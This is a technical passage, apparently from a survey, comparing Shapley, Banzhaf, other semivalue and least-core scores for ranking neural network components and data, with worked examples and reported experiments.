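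Casajus proved that the Banzhaf value is the only value that satisfies both 2-efficiency and the rule that a component which always adds the same amount scores that amount. Linearity and equal treatment follow from these two rules. Earlier characterisations, including one of his own, had assumed more than they needed. A network with three components illustrates part of the proof. Merging two of them leaves a two-component network, where the Banzhaf and Shapley values agree. By 2-efficiency, the merged component's score is the sum of the pair's original scores. Merging each of the three pairs separately gives three such sums, which determine the three individual scores. The same step leads from three components to four, and so on.

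The axiom has some appeal for networks because the boundaries between components are partly a matter of choice. A researcher who has scored two heads separately can add their Banzhaf values to get their score as one unit, without new ablations. But merging can change the other components' scores. In the table, C's Banzhaf value doubles when A and B merge, moving C from below D to above it. The rule also doesn't extend to larger groups. The separate values of A, B and C sum to 0.75, but the three would score 1.0 as a single component. A Banzhaf ranking therefore still depends on how the researcher divides the network into components.

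### Choosing weights to suit the purpose

The practical case for semivalues is that different uses of a ranking involve different coalitions. *Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) argues that model performance usually isn't directly tied to money, so the individual values don't need to add up to the total. Without that requirement, the weights can favour the coalitions that matter for the task, for example by setting p in a weighted Banzhaf value to the fraction of components that will remain after pruning.

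Most of the evidence for tailoring the weights comes from studies of training data. Kwon and Zou treated training examples as the players and a model's performance after training on a subset as the score. They mislabelled a tenth of the examples in sets of 200. Correctly labelled examples contributed clearly more than mislabelled ones in small subsets, but the two groups were hard to tell apart in subsets of more than 150. This suggests giving more weight to small subsets when the aim is to find labelling errors.

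Kwon and Zou then compared several semivalues on 15 datasets, using a simple classifier (logistic regression). The first row below gives each method's F1 for detecting mislabelled examples, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed errors and false alarms. The second row gives the accuracy of a model trained on a quarter of the examples, with higher-scoring examples more likely to be chosen.

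| Task | Beta(16,1) | Beta(4,1) | Shapley | Beta(1,4) | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding wrong labels (F1) | 0.458 | 0.451 | 0.411 | 0.259 | 0.178 |
| Training on a quarter of the data (accuracy) | 0.757 | 0.757 | 0.749 | 0.612 | 0.564 |

The advantage over the Shapley value is clear in the first task and small in the second. In the second task, Beta(1,4) and leave-one-out scores did worse than random selection, which gave an accuracy of 0.722. At the opposite extreme, a score based only on adding an example to one other example averaged 0.442 for finding wrong labels, below both Beta(16,1) and Beta(4,1), because training often failed with so little data.

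The best weights also depended on the task. Beta(16,1) did best when Kwon and Zou built up a training set from the highest-scoring examples. When they started with the full set and removed the lowest-scoring examples, the Shapley value was slightly better. They attribute this to removal starting with large sets, to which Beta(16,1) gives very little weight. Li and Yu also found that no single semivalue was best across all the settings in their experiments on training data.

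The preference for small coalitions is unlikely to carry over to networks. A classifier trained on a few dozen examples can still work, but a network with most of its parts removed may not. In Ghorbani and Zou's experiments, removing about a tenth of Inception-v3's filters at random ruined the network. Beta(16,1) keeps an average of only 6 per cent of components on, so nearly all its measurements would come from a broken network.

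The Banzhaf value would have the same problem. With 17,216 filters, almost every coalition has between 48 and 52 per cent of them on. If accuracy is already at chance with 90 per cent on, adding one more filter to a coalition of half the filters will rarely change accuracy. Every filter's Banzhaf value would be close to zero, and the ranking would be mostly noise. A weighted Banzhaf value with p at 0.95 or above would avoid this because most of its weight would be on coalitions where the network still works. This prediction follows from the weights and the reported damage, but Ghorbani and Zou did not calculate Banzhaf values.

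Favouring large coalitions has disadvantages too. Nagarajan, Yamauchi and Kera (2026), in *Seeing Through Distractions*, studied image features rather than network components. They trained a classifier on animal photographs with a red marker on every dog and some of the cats. The marker became a cue for "dog", so it could lower the classifier's score for "cat" in a complete cat photograph. Such a feature may help when little of the animal is visible and hurt only when the rest of the image is present. Weights that favour large coalitions reveal the harm, but Nagarajan and colleagues warn that a feature's support for the correct class in smaller contexts can be genuine, so extreme weights in either direction can mislead.

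They show that for any player whose average contribution never rises as coalitions get larger, moving weight from smaller coalitions to larger ones cannot increase its score. Head A is such a player, so its score falls steadily as p increases. By contrast, a component that needs others to work scores higher as p increases. If two heads are useful only together, each one's weighted Banzhaf value is p times their joint contribution. The choice of p therefore affects whether the ranking favors components that can work alone or those that depend on others.

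### The objection that the choice is arbitrary

A critic can reply that this freedom undermines the case for using axioms. The Shapley axioms produce one answer, while the semivalue axioms permit infinitely many, which can contradict each other. In the four-head example, a researcher could choose p = 0.5 to put D first or p = 0.4 to put it last. Kwon and Zou accept that losing uniqueness is a potential drawback, and Wang and Jia say that the theory does not determine which semivalue to use.

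Kwon and Zou give a partial answer by proving that two semivalues whose scores have the same sum in every possible game must be identical. A researcher who knows what the scores should sum to in every game therefore has only one semivalue to choose from. But it is hard to see how a researcher could know this, except by adopting the Shapley rule that the scores sum to the full network's gain.

The same result also weakens the critic's argument, because any semivalue becomes unique once an axiom specifies its total. Casajus and colleagues show this for the Banzhaf value. They replace efficiency with "Banzhaf efficiency", which requires the scores to sum to the Banzhaf total, and only the Banzhaf value satisfies the revised axioms. The new axiom is plainly tailored to its result, so it is not enough reason to adopt the Banzhaf value. Uniqueness is therefore weak evidence for a score unless the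 researcher has reason to want the axiom that produces it. Ranking components doesn't require dividing a total, so the Shapley value's uniform distribution over t is as much a choice as the Banzhaf value's fixed t of 1/2.

The more serious danger is choosing the weights after seeing the rankings. A researcher who tries many values of p and reports the best one has fitted p to the test, and the result may not hold on new data. The researcher can avoid this by choosing p for the intended use before computing any scores, or by tuning p on one set of inputs and testing the ranking on another. If the intended use doesn't determine p, the researcher can compute the scores at several values and report where the order changes. A high rank that holds from p = 0.5 to p = 0.95 is much stronger evidence of a component's importance than one that holds only within a narrow range.

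## The case for the least core

The Shapley value and the other semivalues average marginal contributions. The least core instead divides the full score so that no group of components gets much less credit than the score it produces on its own.

### The core and why it can be empty

Suppose all coalition scores are measured relative to the network with everything off, so that v(none) = 0, and let x(S) be the sum of the scores given to the components in S. The core is the set of allocations that satisfy

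x(all) = v(all), and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

The idea behind the least core comes from economics. *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (Gemp, Mao and colleagues, 2024) explains that a group of people has a reason to leave if they receive less in total than they could earn by themselves. *In-Context Credit Assignment via the Core* (Harris, Prasad and Trockman, 2026) uses this idea to pay creators whose work a language model draws on. Attention heads can't leave a network, so this reason doesn't apply to them. For components, the core condition means only that a group's scores add up to at least what the group can achieve alone.

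Often no allocation meets the condition. In the four-head example, A, B and C would each need at least 1.0 and D at least 0.3, a total of 3.3, but there is only 1.3 to divide. Harris and colleagues note that when every coalition scores either 0 or 1, the core is empty unless some player belongs to every coalition that scores 1. A network with a backup for each component has no such player.

### The least core as a linear program

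The least core relaxes the condition by the same amount ε for every coalition and makes ε as small as possible:

minimise ε
subject to x(all) = v(all),
and x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε for every coalition S.

This is a linear program, meaning that the objective and all the constraints are linear in the unknowns (ε and the n scores). The least core is the set of allocations that achieve the smallest possible ε, written ε*. The constraint for the empty coalition prevents ε from being negative, so when the core is non-empty, ε* is 0 and the least core is the core.

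The four-head example can be solved by hand. The constraints for A, B and C alone add up to

x(A) + x(B) + x(C) ≥ 3 − 3ε,

and those for the pairs AD, BD and CD add up to

x(A) + x(B) + x(C) + 3x(D) ≥ 3.9 − 3ε.

Adding twice the first inequality to the second gives 3.9 ≥ 9.9 − 9ε, where 3.9 is three times the total. So ε must be at least 2/3. When ε = 2/3, all six constraints hold with equality, so A, B and C each get 1/3 and D gets 0.3.

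| Coalition | Its own score | Sum of its members' scores | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| A and D | 1.3 | 0.633 | 0.667 |
| A and B | 1.0 | 0.667 | 0.333 |
| A, B and C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| D | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

These are also the Shapley values, so the example gives no reason to prefer one method to the other.

### Choosing one allocation

The four-head example has only one least core allocation, but many networks have more. One example is Ancona and colleagues' small network for finding the larger of two numbers. When the score is the reduction in squared error, ε* is 8.33, and every least core allocation gives the sum neuron 37.5 and the disconnected neuron 0. The two difference neurons can split the remaining 12.5 in any way that gives each at least 2.08. A ranking therefore requires a rule for choosing one allocation.

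The egalitarian least core is the allocation with the smallest sum of squares, which here gives each difference neuron 6.25. An older rule, the nucleolus, minimises the largest shortfall, then the next largest, and so on until one allocation remains. Kera, Yamauchi and Nagarajan (2026), in *Rethinking Least-Core Computation in Contextual-Distractor Games*, approximate it with the entropic least core, which replaces the largest shortfall with a smooth function of all of them:

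minimise η log Σ_S exp[(v(S) − x(S))/η], subject to x(all) = v(all).

The sum leaves out the empty and full coalitions, and the positive number η controls the smoothing. When η is small, the coalitions with the largest shortfalls dominate the sum, and the solver repeatedly moves credit towards the components that appear in them most often. Each η gives exactly one solution, whose largest shortfall is within η log(2ⁿ − 2) of the minimum. As η shrinks to zero, the solution approaches the nucleolus.

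An invented game from Kera and colleagues shows how much the rule can matter. Four useful players add 6, 8, 12 and 14, and two distractors add 5 each. A group also earns a bonus of 60 if it contains all four useful players and neither distractor. The full group therefore scores 50, while the useful four score 100 on their own. The constraint for the useful four limits the distractors' combined share to at most −50 + ε, and the distractors' own constraint requires it to be at least 10 − ε. So ε* is 30, and the distractors together get −20 in every least-core allocation.

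| Player | Shapley | Linear program with no rule | Egalitarian | Entropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Useful, adds 6 | 7 | 6 | 17.5 | 13.5 |
| Useful, adds 8 | 9 | 8 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| Useful, adds 12 | 13 | 12 | 17.5 | 19.5 |
| Useful, adds 14 | 15 | 44 | 17.5 | 21.5 |
| First distractor | 3 | 5 | −10 | −10 |
| Second distractor | 3 | −25 | −10 | −10 |

Without a rule for choosing among least-core solutions, the solver gave two identical players 5 and −25. The egalitarian rule treats them alike, but it also gives the same score to four players of different value. This is a serious drawback for ranking, because an engineer who wanted to keep two of the four couldn't use the scores to choose. The entropic rule ranks the four in the right order.

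Delbianco and Tohmé (2026), in *Stability Bands for Feature Attribution*, suggest reporting each player's full range over the core, or over the least core if the core is empty. In the network of Ancona and colleagues, each difference neuron would have a range of 2.08 to 10.42. Delbianco and Tohmé also prove that when players interact only in pairs, the nucleolus (in the version that allows negative scores) equals the Shapley value. The nucleolus, like the Banzhaf value, can therefore differ from the Shapley value only when there are interactions among three or more components. Such interactions do occur in trained models. Delbianco and Tohmé scored all 2¹⁵ coalitions of the input features of a model that forecasts retail orders. The core was empty, and the nucleolus differed from the Shapley value by up to 0.19, with scores that sum to 1.

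### Every axiom except linearity

Li and colleagues prove that the egalitarian least core satisfies efficiency, equal treatment, monotonicity and consistency, but not linearity. The linear program includes efficiency as a constraint. Equal treatment follows from the selection rule. If two interchangeable components had different scores, replacing both with their average would keep the largest shortfall at its minimum and reduce the sum of squares, so the original allocation could not have been the egalitarian one.

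Two heads are enough to show how linearity fails. Suppose they are tested on French and German, with these results.

| Test | Head 1 alone | Head 2 alone | Both heads | Score of head 1 | Score of head 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| German | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Both tests added together | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

Adding the French and German scores gives 1.5 and 0.5, but the combined test gives 2 and 0. On the French test the core is non-empty, and the egalitarian rule picks its most equal allocation. On the other two tests there is only one allocation to pick. A researcher therefore can't score heads on each task separately and then average the results, and must solve the program again if the mix of tasks changes.

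Li and colleagues argue that linearity also has a drawback. They found two four-player games for which the Shapley value gives the best possible ranking by inclusion AUC, but when the games are added together, it gives the worst possible ranking. The example shows that Shapley rankings can fail, but not that the egalitarian least core would do better. In tests on tabular features, the egalitarian least core had the highest inclusion AUC on only two of twelve datasets.

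### A cap based on the leave-one-out score

The main argument for the least core relies on a single constraint, the one for the coalition of everything except component i:

x(all without i) ≥ v(all without i) − ε*.

The scores sum to v(all), so x(i) = v(all) − x(all without i). Substituting this gives

x(i) ≤ v(all) − v(all without i) + ε*.

A component's score can therefore exceed its leave-one-out score by at most ε*. Likewise, a group's total score can exceed the effect of removing the whole group by at most ε*. If removing a component or group improves performance by more than ε*, its score must be negative in every least core allocation. Semivalues don't guarantee this, because help in smaller coalitions can outweigh harm in the full network.

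The cap is useful only when ε* is small. In the four-head example, it limits A to 0.667, twice its actual score, so redundant components can score well above their leave-one-out scores of zero. The distractors in the game above show why groups matter. Removing one distractor from the full group lowers the score by only 5, because the other still blocks the bonus, so the cap for each is 5 + 30 = 35. The cap for the pair is −50 + 30 = −20, which equals their combined score.

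### Features that help in weak contexts and harm in the full one

Nagarajan and colleagues build on this cap. They call a feature or group of features D a contextual distractor if adding it to all the other features lowers the score by at least some positive amount γ. Like the red marker in their cat photographs, D may still help when few other features are present. They also assume that D's average contribution never rises as the number of other features grows.

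Let r_j be D's average contribution to coalitions of j other features, out of m in total, and let w_j be the weight a semivalue gives to that size. D counts as a single player when calculating its semivalue φ(D). For every least core allocation x, the theorem gives

φ(D) − x(D) ≥ Σ_j w_j (r_j − r_m) − ε*.

The semivalue is the weighted average of the r_j, and the cap limits x(D) to r_m + ε*, where r_m is the leave-one-out score. Subtracting that limit from the semivalue gives the right-hand side of the theorem. The inequality holds without the assumption that contributions fall, but the assumption ensures that no term in the sum is negative.

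In the six-player game, the pair of distractors adds 10 to any coalition of up to three useful players but subtracts 50 from the coalition of all four. Treated as a single player, the pair has a Shapley value of (4 × 10 − 50)/5 = −2. The theorem guarantees a gap of at least −2 + 50 − 30 = 18 between this value and the pair's least-core value, which is −20, so the gap is exactly 18. The pair's Shapley value is also negative, although the distractors' separate Shapley values are both positive, so in this game grouping the distractors reveals the harm without switching to the least core.

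A positive average is accurate for a feature that helps in most contexts, so the least core is preferable only if we care about the feature's effect when everything else is present.

### Tests on image patches

Nagarajan and colleagues tested their theory on image patches rather than network components. The first test used the red-marker photographs, with the classifier's logit for "cat" as the score. They divided each photograph into 64 patches, estimated Shapley values from 100 random orders, and solved the least core program with 6,400 sampled coalitions plus the empty and full ones. The budgets were similar, since 100 orders of 64 patches also give 6,400 marginal contributions.

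For each of two classifiers, they kept 100 cat photographs in which the marker helped in weak contexts and hurt in strong ones. In ResNet-50, a convolutional network, the marker changed the logit by an average of 0.351 in weak contexts and −0.373 in strong ones. In ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, the averages were 0.917 and −1.331. The table gives the average score of a patch largely covered by the marker, based on the photographs that had such patches (74 for ResNet-50 and 80 for ViT-B/16).

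| Classifier | Least core | Shapley | Banzhaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.041 | 0.220 | 0.076 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.221 | 0.419 | 0.355 |

The least core gave the marker less credit than the Shapley value did in both classifiers, but the two were estimated from different mixes of coalition sizes. The least core sample included each patch with probability 1/2, so most coalitions had about 32 patches, whereas the Shapley estimates covered all sizes equally. Nagarajan and colleagues acknowledge that sampling may explain part of the difference. The Banzhaf value uses the same mix of sizes as the least core sample. Comparing the least core with the Banzhaf value instead removed most of the difference in ResNet-50, but a large difference remained in ViT-B/16.

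The sampling also weakens the link to the theorem, whose proof uses the constraint for the coalition of all patches except the marker. That coalition will almost never come up when a random half of the patches is drawn, and it wasn't one of the two added by hand. The experiment therefore supports the prediction that the least core gives the marker less credit, but it doesn't test the mechanism in the proof.

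A semivalue can also give the marker a low score. When Nagarajan and colleagues treated the whole marker as one player, its weighted Banzhaf value in ResNet-50 was 0.457 above the least core score at p = 0.2 and 0.145 below it at p = 0.8. In ViT-B/16, the value was 1.742 above the least core score at p = 0.2 and 0.093 below it at p = 0.8.

The second test used Salient ImageNet, a set of photographs with labels for features that a classifier may be using wrongly and that human annotators had judged not to be part of the main object. Nagarajan and colleagues kept regions that raised the correct class's logit in weak contexts and lowered it in strong ones, which gave 354 cases for ResNet-50 and 108 for ViT-B/16. For comparison, they chose 200 other regions for each classifier that affected the output without this reversal. Each photograph had 49 patches. The least core scores used the egalitarian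 rule.

| Classifier and type of region | Average Shapley total | Average least core total | Cases where Shapley was higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, distractors | 2.338 | 1.262 | 82.5% |
| ResNet-50, other regions | 0.614 | 0.838 | 33.1% |
| ViT-B/16, distractors | 2.177 | 1.645 | 80.6% |
| ViT-B/16, other regions | 1.810 | 1.959 | 40.5% |

The comparison regions show that the least core doesn't simply give everything less credit. In one photograph of a stove, adding the fire when most of the stove was already visible lowered the "stove" logit from 9.00 to 7.80. The fire's total was 3.60 by Shapley value and 0.85 by least core. In a photograph of a flagpole, adding the American flag lowered the logit from 9.87 to 7.05, and the flag's totals were 3.76 by Shapley value and 1.77 by least core.

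Both least core totals are still positive, as are the averages for the distractors in the table. The least core reduced the credit given to these regions but did not identify them as harmful, so removing only players with negative scores would have left the fire and the flag in place.

### Too many coalitions

The linear program has a constraint for every coalition. There are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ coalitions for 64 patches and about 2 × 10⁴³ for the 144 heads of BERT, so researchers have to use a sample. Harris and colleagues cite a guarantee by Yan and Procaccia that a sample growing roughly in line with the number of players will satisfy most of the constraints. But the coalitions that reveal harm may be among the few whose constraints are not satisfied.

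Kera and colleagues measured this effect in 60 invented games with 10 or 14 players. The table gives average precision for identifying useful and harmful players. A score of 1 means all players of that kind rank ahead of the others.

| Coalitions used | Egalitarian, useful | Egalitarian, harmful | Shapley, useful | Shapley, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.794 |
| Half | 0.999 | 0.967 | 0.920 | 0.689 |
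| A tenth | 0.983 | 0.879 | 0.883 | 0.546 |

Sampling hid harmful players more than useful ones, and the entropic rule had the same problem, falling to 0.860 for harmful players. But the Shapley value did worse at every sample size, so this is a reason to distrust sampled least core scores, not to prefer Shapley values. The games were designed to contain distractors, which favours the least core. A tenth of the coalitions is at most about 1,600 in these games, but no feasible sample for BERT's heads would come close to that share.

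One partial remedy is to include all n leave-one-out coalitions in the sample, so that each component's score would exceed its leave-one-out score by at most the ε found from the sample. This would catch a single harmful head, but not a pair like the two distractors, whose harm appears only when both are removed.

Gemp and colleagues avoid solving the linear program by adjusting the scores step by step as they sample coalitions. However, their method doesn't allow negative scores, so it can't identify harmful components.

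The least core can also depend heavily on a small fraction of coalitions. Harris and colleagues describe a game that scores 1 only when every member of one particular half of the players is present, so ε* is 0. If the other half can also score 1 by itself, ε* rises to 1/2, even though only about one coalition in 2^(n/2) changes value. (Their formula has "and" where this result requires "or".) This increase is reasonable because the second half is now a complete backup for the first, but a random sample would probably miss every coalition that reveals the backup.

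### Whether the argument applies to attention heads

Some attention heads harm performance in the full network. In *Can Capability Enhancement Be Localized?*, Nguyen, Bair and Kolter (2026) looked for sets of up to three heads whose removal improves a language model. They zero-ablated every head individually, took the ten best candidates, tried every pair and triple of them, and checked the best set on new questions. Accuracy rose in all twelve combinations of three models and four tasks. The largest gain was on arithmetic in SmolLM3, from 70.4 to 83.5 per cent, and the smallest was 1.29 percentage points.

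These sets meet the definition of a contextual distractor, because adding them back to the rest of the network lowers the score. But the argument against Shapley values also requires the heads to help when many others are off, and Nguyen and colleagues never removed more than three heads. If a network performs at chance with most of its heads off, a harmful head will contribute about zero in that state. Its Shapley value would then be negative too, though possibly very close to zero.

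Nguyen and colleagues' explanation also gives the least core no advantage. They analyse a simplified model trained on two tasks that need different responses to the same input feature. Training settles on a compromise, which helps one task and adds error to the other. If the head that carries this feature carries nothing else, its effect on the second task's squared error is the same whichever other heads are on. By the consistency axiom, every semivalue and the egalitarian least core must then give it the same negative score. They present this as one possible mechanism and do not claim it explains the gains in real models.

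The size of ε* is another obstacle. In the SmolLM3 case, the cap on the harmful set's total score is −13.1 + ε* percentage points, so a negative score is guaranteed only if ε* is below 13.1. Assuming accuracy is zero with all heads off, the constraints for the harmful set and for the remaining heads require ε* to be at least 6.55. Redundancy elsewhere in the network could push it much higher. If two separate groups of heads could each reach 70.4 per cent alone, ε* would be at least 35.2. The cap would then be at least 22.1, so the harmful set could receive a positive score.

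Researchers can find heads like these without the least core, as Nguyen and colleagues did with leave-one-out scores and a small search over pairs and triples. The least core would be more useful for harm spread over larger groups, where such a search becomes impractical. To test whether heads behave like the red marker, a researcher could measure the effect of Nguyen and colleagues' sets with a tenth, a quarter and half of the other heads switched off.

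## Whether a ranking needs scores that add up

The six main scores differ on only two of the five axioms.

| Score | Efficiency | Linearity | Equal treatment | Monotonicity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Shapley | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Banzhaf | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weighted Banzhaf | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Beta Shapley, except Beta(1,1) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
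| Egalitarian least core | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Four rows are identical, because those scores differ only in the weights they put on coalitions.

Dividing credit requires efficiency. Linearity is also useful, because it gives the same shares whether we divide the credit task by task or all at once. The least core doesn't guarantee linearity, but Harris and colleagues chose it to pay creators because their priority was to avoid systematically underpaying any group.

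### Restoring the sum

A researcher can often make the values add up to the full score without changing the ranking. In the four-head example, the Banzhaf values sum to 1.05 and the full score is 1.3. Multiplying each value by 1.3/1.05 makes up the difference, as does adding 0.0625 to each.

| Head | Shapley | Banzhaf | Banzhaf, multiplied | Banzhaf, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C, each | 0.333 | 0.25 | 0.310 | 0.3125 |
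| D | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.371 | 0.3625 |
| Total | 1.3 | 1.05 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

D still ranks first in both adjusted columns, so making the scores add up to the correct total gives no reason to prefer the Shapley order over the Banzhaf order, or the reverse.

The adjusted scores violate other axioms. Consistency requires D to score 0.3, but neither adjustment gives it that score. Shifting also gives credit to idle components, so a fifth head with no effect would get 0.05. Multiplying leaves an idle head at zero but breaks linearity, because the factor changes from game to game. Only the Shapley value satisfies all the axioms in its uniqueness theorem, so any other way of making the scores add up must violate at least one of them.

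Multiplying the scores by a common factor so that they add up to the network's gain reverses the ranking if their original sum and the gain have opposite signs, because the factor is then negative. The order can also change when a researcher rescales the scores for each input before averaging them. Suppose two heads in a larger network score 0.3 and 0.1 on one input, and 0.1 and 0.2 on another. Their averages are 0.2 and 0.15. If rescaling leaves the first input's scores alone but triples the second's, the averages become 0.3 and 0.35, and the second head moves ahead. Adding the same amount to every component's score never changes the order, but it can turn a negative score positive, so an engineer who removes every component with a negative score would then keep that component.

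### Semivalues as least-squares fits

We can also think of a set of component scores as a simplified model of the network. The model predicts that a coalition will score

b + Σ_{i∈S} xᵢ,

where b is a constant and each component adds a fixed amount xᵢ. Marichal and Mathonet (2010), in *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games*, show that the weighted Banzhaf values are the amounts xᵢ that minimise

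Σ_S p^|S| (1 − p)^(n−|S|) [v(S) − b − Σ_{i∈S} xᵢ]².

The weight on S is the probability of drawing S when each component is on independently with probability p. Because the components are independent, the best xᵢ is the average score with i on minus the average score with i off, which is i's average marginal contribution, or its weighted Banzhaf value.

When p is 1/2, every coalition has the same weight and the fit gives the Banzhaf values. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) includes a short proof, in which b is the average coalition score minus half the sum of the Banzhaf values. In the four-head example, b is 1.025 − 0.525 = 0.5.

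| Heads among A, B, C that are on | Actual score, D off | Fitted score, D off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.5 |
| One | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| Two | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Three | 1.0 | 1.25 |

Turning D on raises both columns by 0.3. The fit is poor because a straight line can't follow a score that jumps to 1.0 and then stays there. Marichal and Mathonet also give a formula for the share of the variation in coalition scores that the fit explains:

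p(1 − p) Σᵢ φᵢ² / Var(v).

Here φᵢ is the weighted Banzhaf value and Var(v) is the variance of the coalition scores under the same weights. The result for the four heads is 53 per cent. A low figure suggests that one number per component can't describe the network well.

*One Sample Fits All* (Li and Yu, 2024) extends the result to other semivalues. If q(s) is a semivalue's weight on a coalition of s other components, the corresponding fit gives each coalition of size s a weight of q(s − 1) + q(s), for sizes from 1 to n − 1. The fitted amounts can differ from the semivalue only by the same constant for every component, so the ranking is the same. With the Shapley weights and no weight on the empty and full coalitions, the fit gives A, B and C 0.208 each and D 0.175, each 0.125 below its Shapley value. Requiring the fit to match the empty and full coalitions exactly removes this gap.

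If we impose the same requirement on the equal-weight fit, we get the shifted Banzhaf values in the earlier table. Game theorists call the results of such constrained fits least-square values. *Characterizing the ELS Values with Fixed-Population Invariance Axioms* (2025) places them in the wider class of efficient, linear and symmetric values.

Fitting is also a practical way to estimate scores from a sample of coalitions, as in *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024). But it doesn't settle which score to use, because every linear value comes from some least-squares problem, according to *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Games* (2016). The researcher still has to decide which coalitions the model should fit most closely, which is the same as choosing p or the distribution of t.

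### Inclusion AUC

Li and colleagues judge a ranking by its inclusion AUC,

v(S₁) + v(S₂) + … + v(Sₙ),

where S_k contains the k highest-ranked components. For an additive model, the amount for the top component counts n times, the next n − 1 times, and so on, so the best order puts the largest amounts first. A semivalue ranking is therefore the best possible order for its own fitted model, but it may not be the best for the actual network.

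| Order in which the heads are added | Coalition scores | Inclusion AUC |
|---|---|---|
| D, A, B, C | 0.3, 1.3, 1.3, 1.3 | 4.2 |
| A, B, C, D | 1.0, 1.0, 1.0, 1.3 | 4.3 |
| A, D, B, C | 1.0, 1.3, 1.3, 1.3 | 4.9 |

The best order puts D between A and the other two components, B and C. None of the six scores can produce this order, because equal treatment requires A, B and C to tie. The equal treatment axiom makes sense for sharing credit, but it can prevent the best ranking.

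### The least core as a worst-case fit

The least core also fits an additive model, but it minimises the largest violation of a set of limits instead of a sum of squared errors. Li and colleagues show that, with v(none) set to 0, the limits for each group S are

v(S) − ε ≤ x(S) ≤ v(all) − v(all without S) + ε.

The lower limit is the usual constraint for S, and the upper limit is the cap based on the effect of removing S.

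Li and colleagues argue that efficiency prevents a close fit here, because it makes the upper limit depend on the rest of the network instead of v(S). They propose dropping efficiency and minimising

Σ_S |v(S) − b − Σ_{i∈S} xᵢ|^r.

Setting r to 2 gives the Banzhaf values. Larger values of r give the largest errors more weight, and in the limit only the largest error counts. If several solutions have the same largest error, the scores come from the one with the smallest sum of squares. These scores provably satisfy equal treatment, monotonicity and consistency for every r above 1, including the limit. With three or more components, the scores are linear only when r is 2.

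The type of fit can change the ranking even when every coalition has the same weight. In the four-head example, minimising squared error gives A 0.25 and puts D first, while minimising the largest error gives A 0.333 and puts D last.

### The case against linearity

Li and colleagues object to linearity mainly because it discards too much information. For n components, a linear method reduces 2ⁿ coalition scores to n values, so very different games can have identical values. The games in which every Shapley value is zero form a space of 2ⁿ − n dimensions. With four components, that is 12 of the 16 dimensions in the space of all games.

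They build these games from a simple type that scores 1 when exactly one member of a chosen group is on and 0 otherwise. When the members are turned on in random order, the first adds 1 and the second subtracts 1. Each member is equally likely to be first or second, so its Shapley value is zero.

Adding such a game to another doesn't change the Shapley values but can change the best order. With three components and the group {1, 2}, the orders (1, 3, 2) and (2, 3, 1) have an inclusion AUC of 2, while the other four have 1. With the group {1, 3}, the best orders put component 2 in the middle instead. Li and colleagues prove a general version for three or more components. They divide the possible orders into at least two classes and show that, for any game and any class, a game can be added that keeps the Shapley values the same and puts all the best orders in that class.

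Dropping linearity doesn't solve the problem in the three-component game. If the group is {1, 2}, component 3 has no effect, so consistency gives it zero. Equal treatment and efficiency then give components 1 and 2 zero as well, so the egalitarian least core gives the same three zeros as the Shapley value. Any method that reduces 2ⁿ scores to n numbers loses information, and the theorem doesn't show that nonlinear methods lose less of what matters for ranking.

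Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *TreeGrad-Ranker*, prove a related result about finding a group that scores highly while everything outside it scores poorly. They measure this by

½[v(S) − v(all without S)].

They show that, for any linear score with more than three players, there are two groups for which no test based on the scores is guaranteed to beat a coin toss at telling which has the higher value. This is a worst-case result about particular pairs of groups, so their description of linear methods as no better than random at this task overstates it.

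The Shapley values in Li and colleagues' four-player example show how adding two well-ranked games can produce the worst possible order.

| Player | First game | Second game | Sum of the games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −5 | 5.25 | 0.25 |
| 2 | −3.67 | 0.42 | −3.25 |
| 3 | −0.33 | −2.42 | −2.75 |
| 4 | 2 | −3.25 | −1.25 |
| Shapley order | 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 1, 4, 3, 2 |
| Inclusion AUC | 10 | 9 | −30 |
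| Best possible AUC | 10 | 9 | 0 |

In the combined game, players 1 and 4 score −16 together, the lowest score of any coalition, and the Shapley ranking puts them first.

Linearity can't be the whole explanation, because the Banzhaf value is linear and does much better on the same game. It gives 1.875 each to players 1 and 3 and −0.625 each to players 2 and 4, so the inclusion AUC is between −7 and −2, depending on how we break ties. The egalitarian least core gives the four players 6, −5, −6 and −2, which also puts players 1 and 4 first, for an inclusion AUC of −20. The comparison is unfair to the Shapley value, since Li and colleagues searched at random for games whose players it would rank badly, and a similar search might find such games for the Banzhaf value. But the example is poor evidence for replacing a linear score with the least core.

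### What linearity makes possible

With a linear method, a head's score for a test set is the average of its scores for the individual examples, because the network's accuracy or loss on the set is also an average over the examples. A researcher who has scored the heads on each example can then find their scores for French alone, German alone or any mixture by reweighting the average. Nonlinear methods require a new optimisation for each mixture, though not new ablations if the researcher has kept the coalition scores.

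Linear scores are less suited to comparing different tasks, because they depend on the units of performance. If one task's coalition scores double, so do its component scores. Marichal and Mathonet suggest using the correlation between a component being on and the coalition score, which is

φᵢ √(p(1 − p)) / σ,

where σ is the standard deviation of the coalition scores. With p at 1/2, this gives 0.34 for each of A, B and C and 0.41 for D. The squares of these correlations sum to 0.53, the share of variation that the additive model explains. The correlations are comparable across tasks, but they are no longer linear, so a researcher can't average them to get the correlation for a mixture.

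### A test on tabular data

Li and colleagues compared the methods on 12 tabular datasets, with input features as the players rather than network components. They trained a small ensemble of boosted decision trees on each dataset and ranked the features separately for each of 100 inputs. The table gives the average inclusion AUC. The Beta Shapley column shows the best of ten settings, one of which is the Shapley value. The last two columns show the fits that minimise the largest error and the sum of the fifth powers of the errors.

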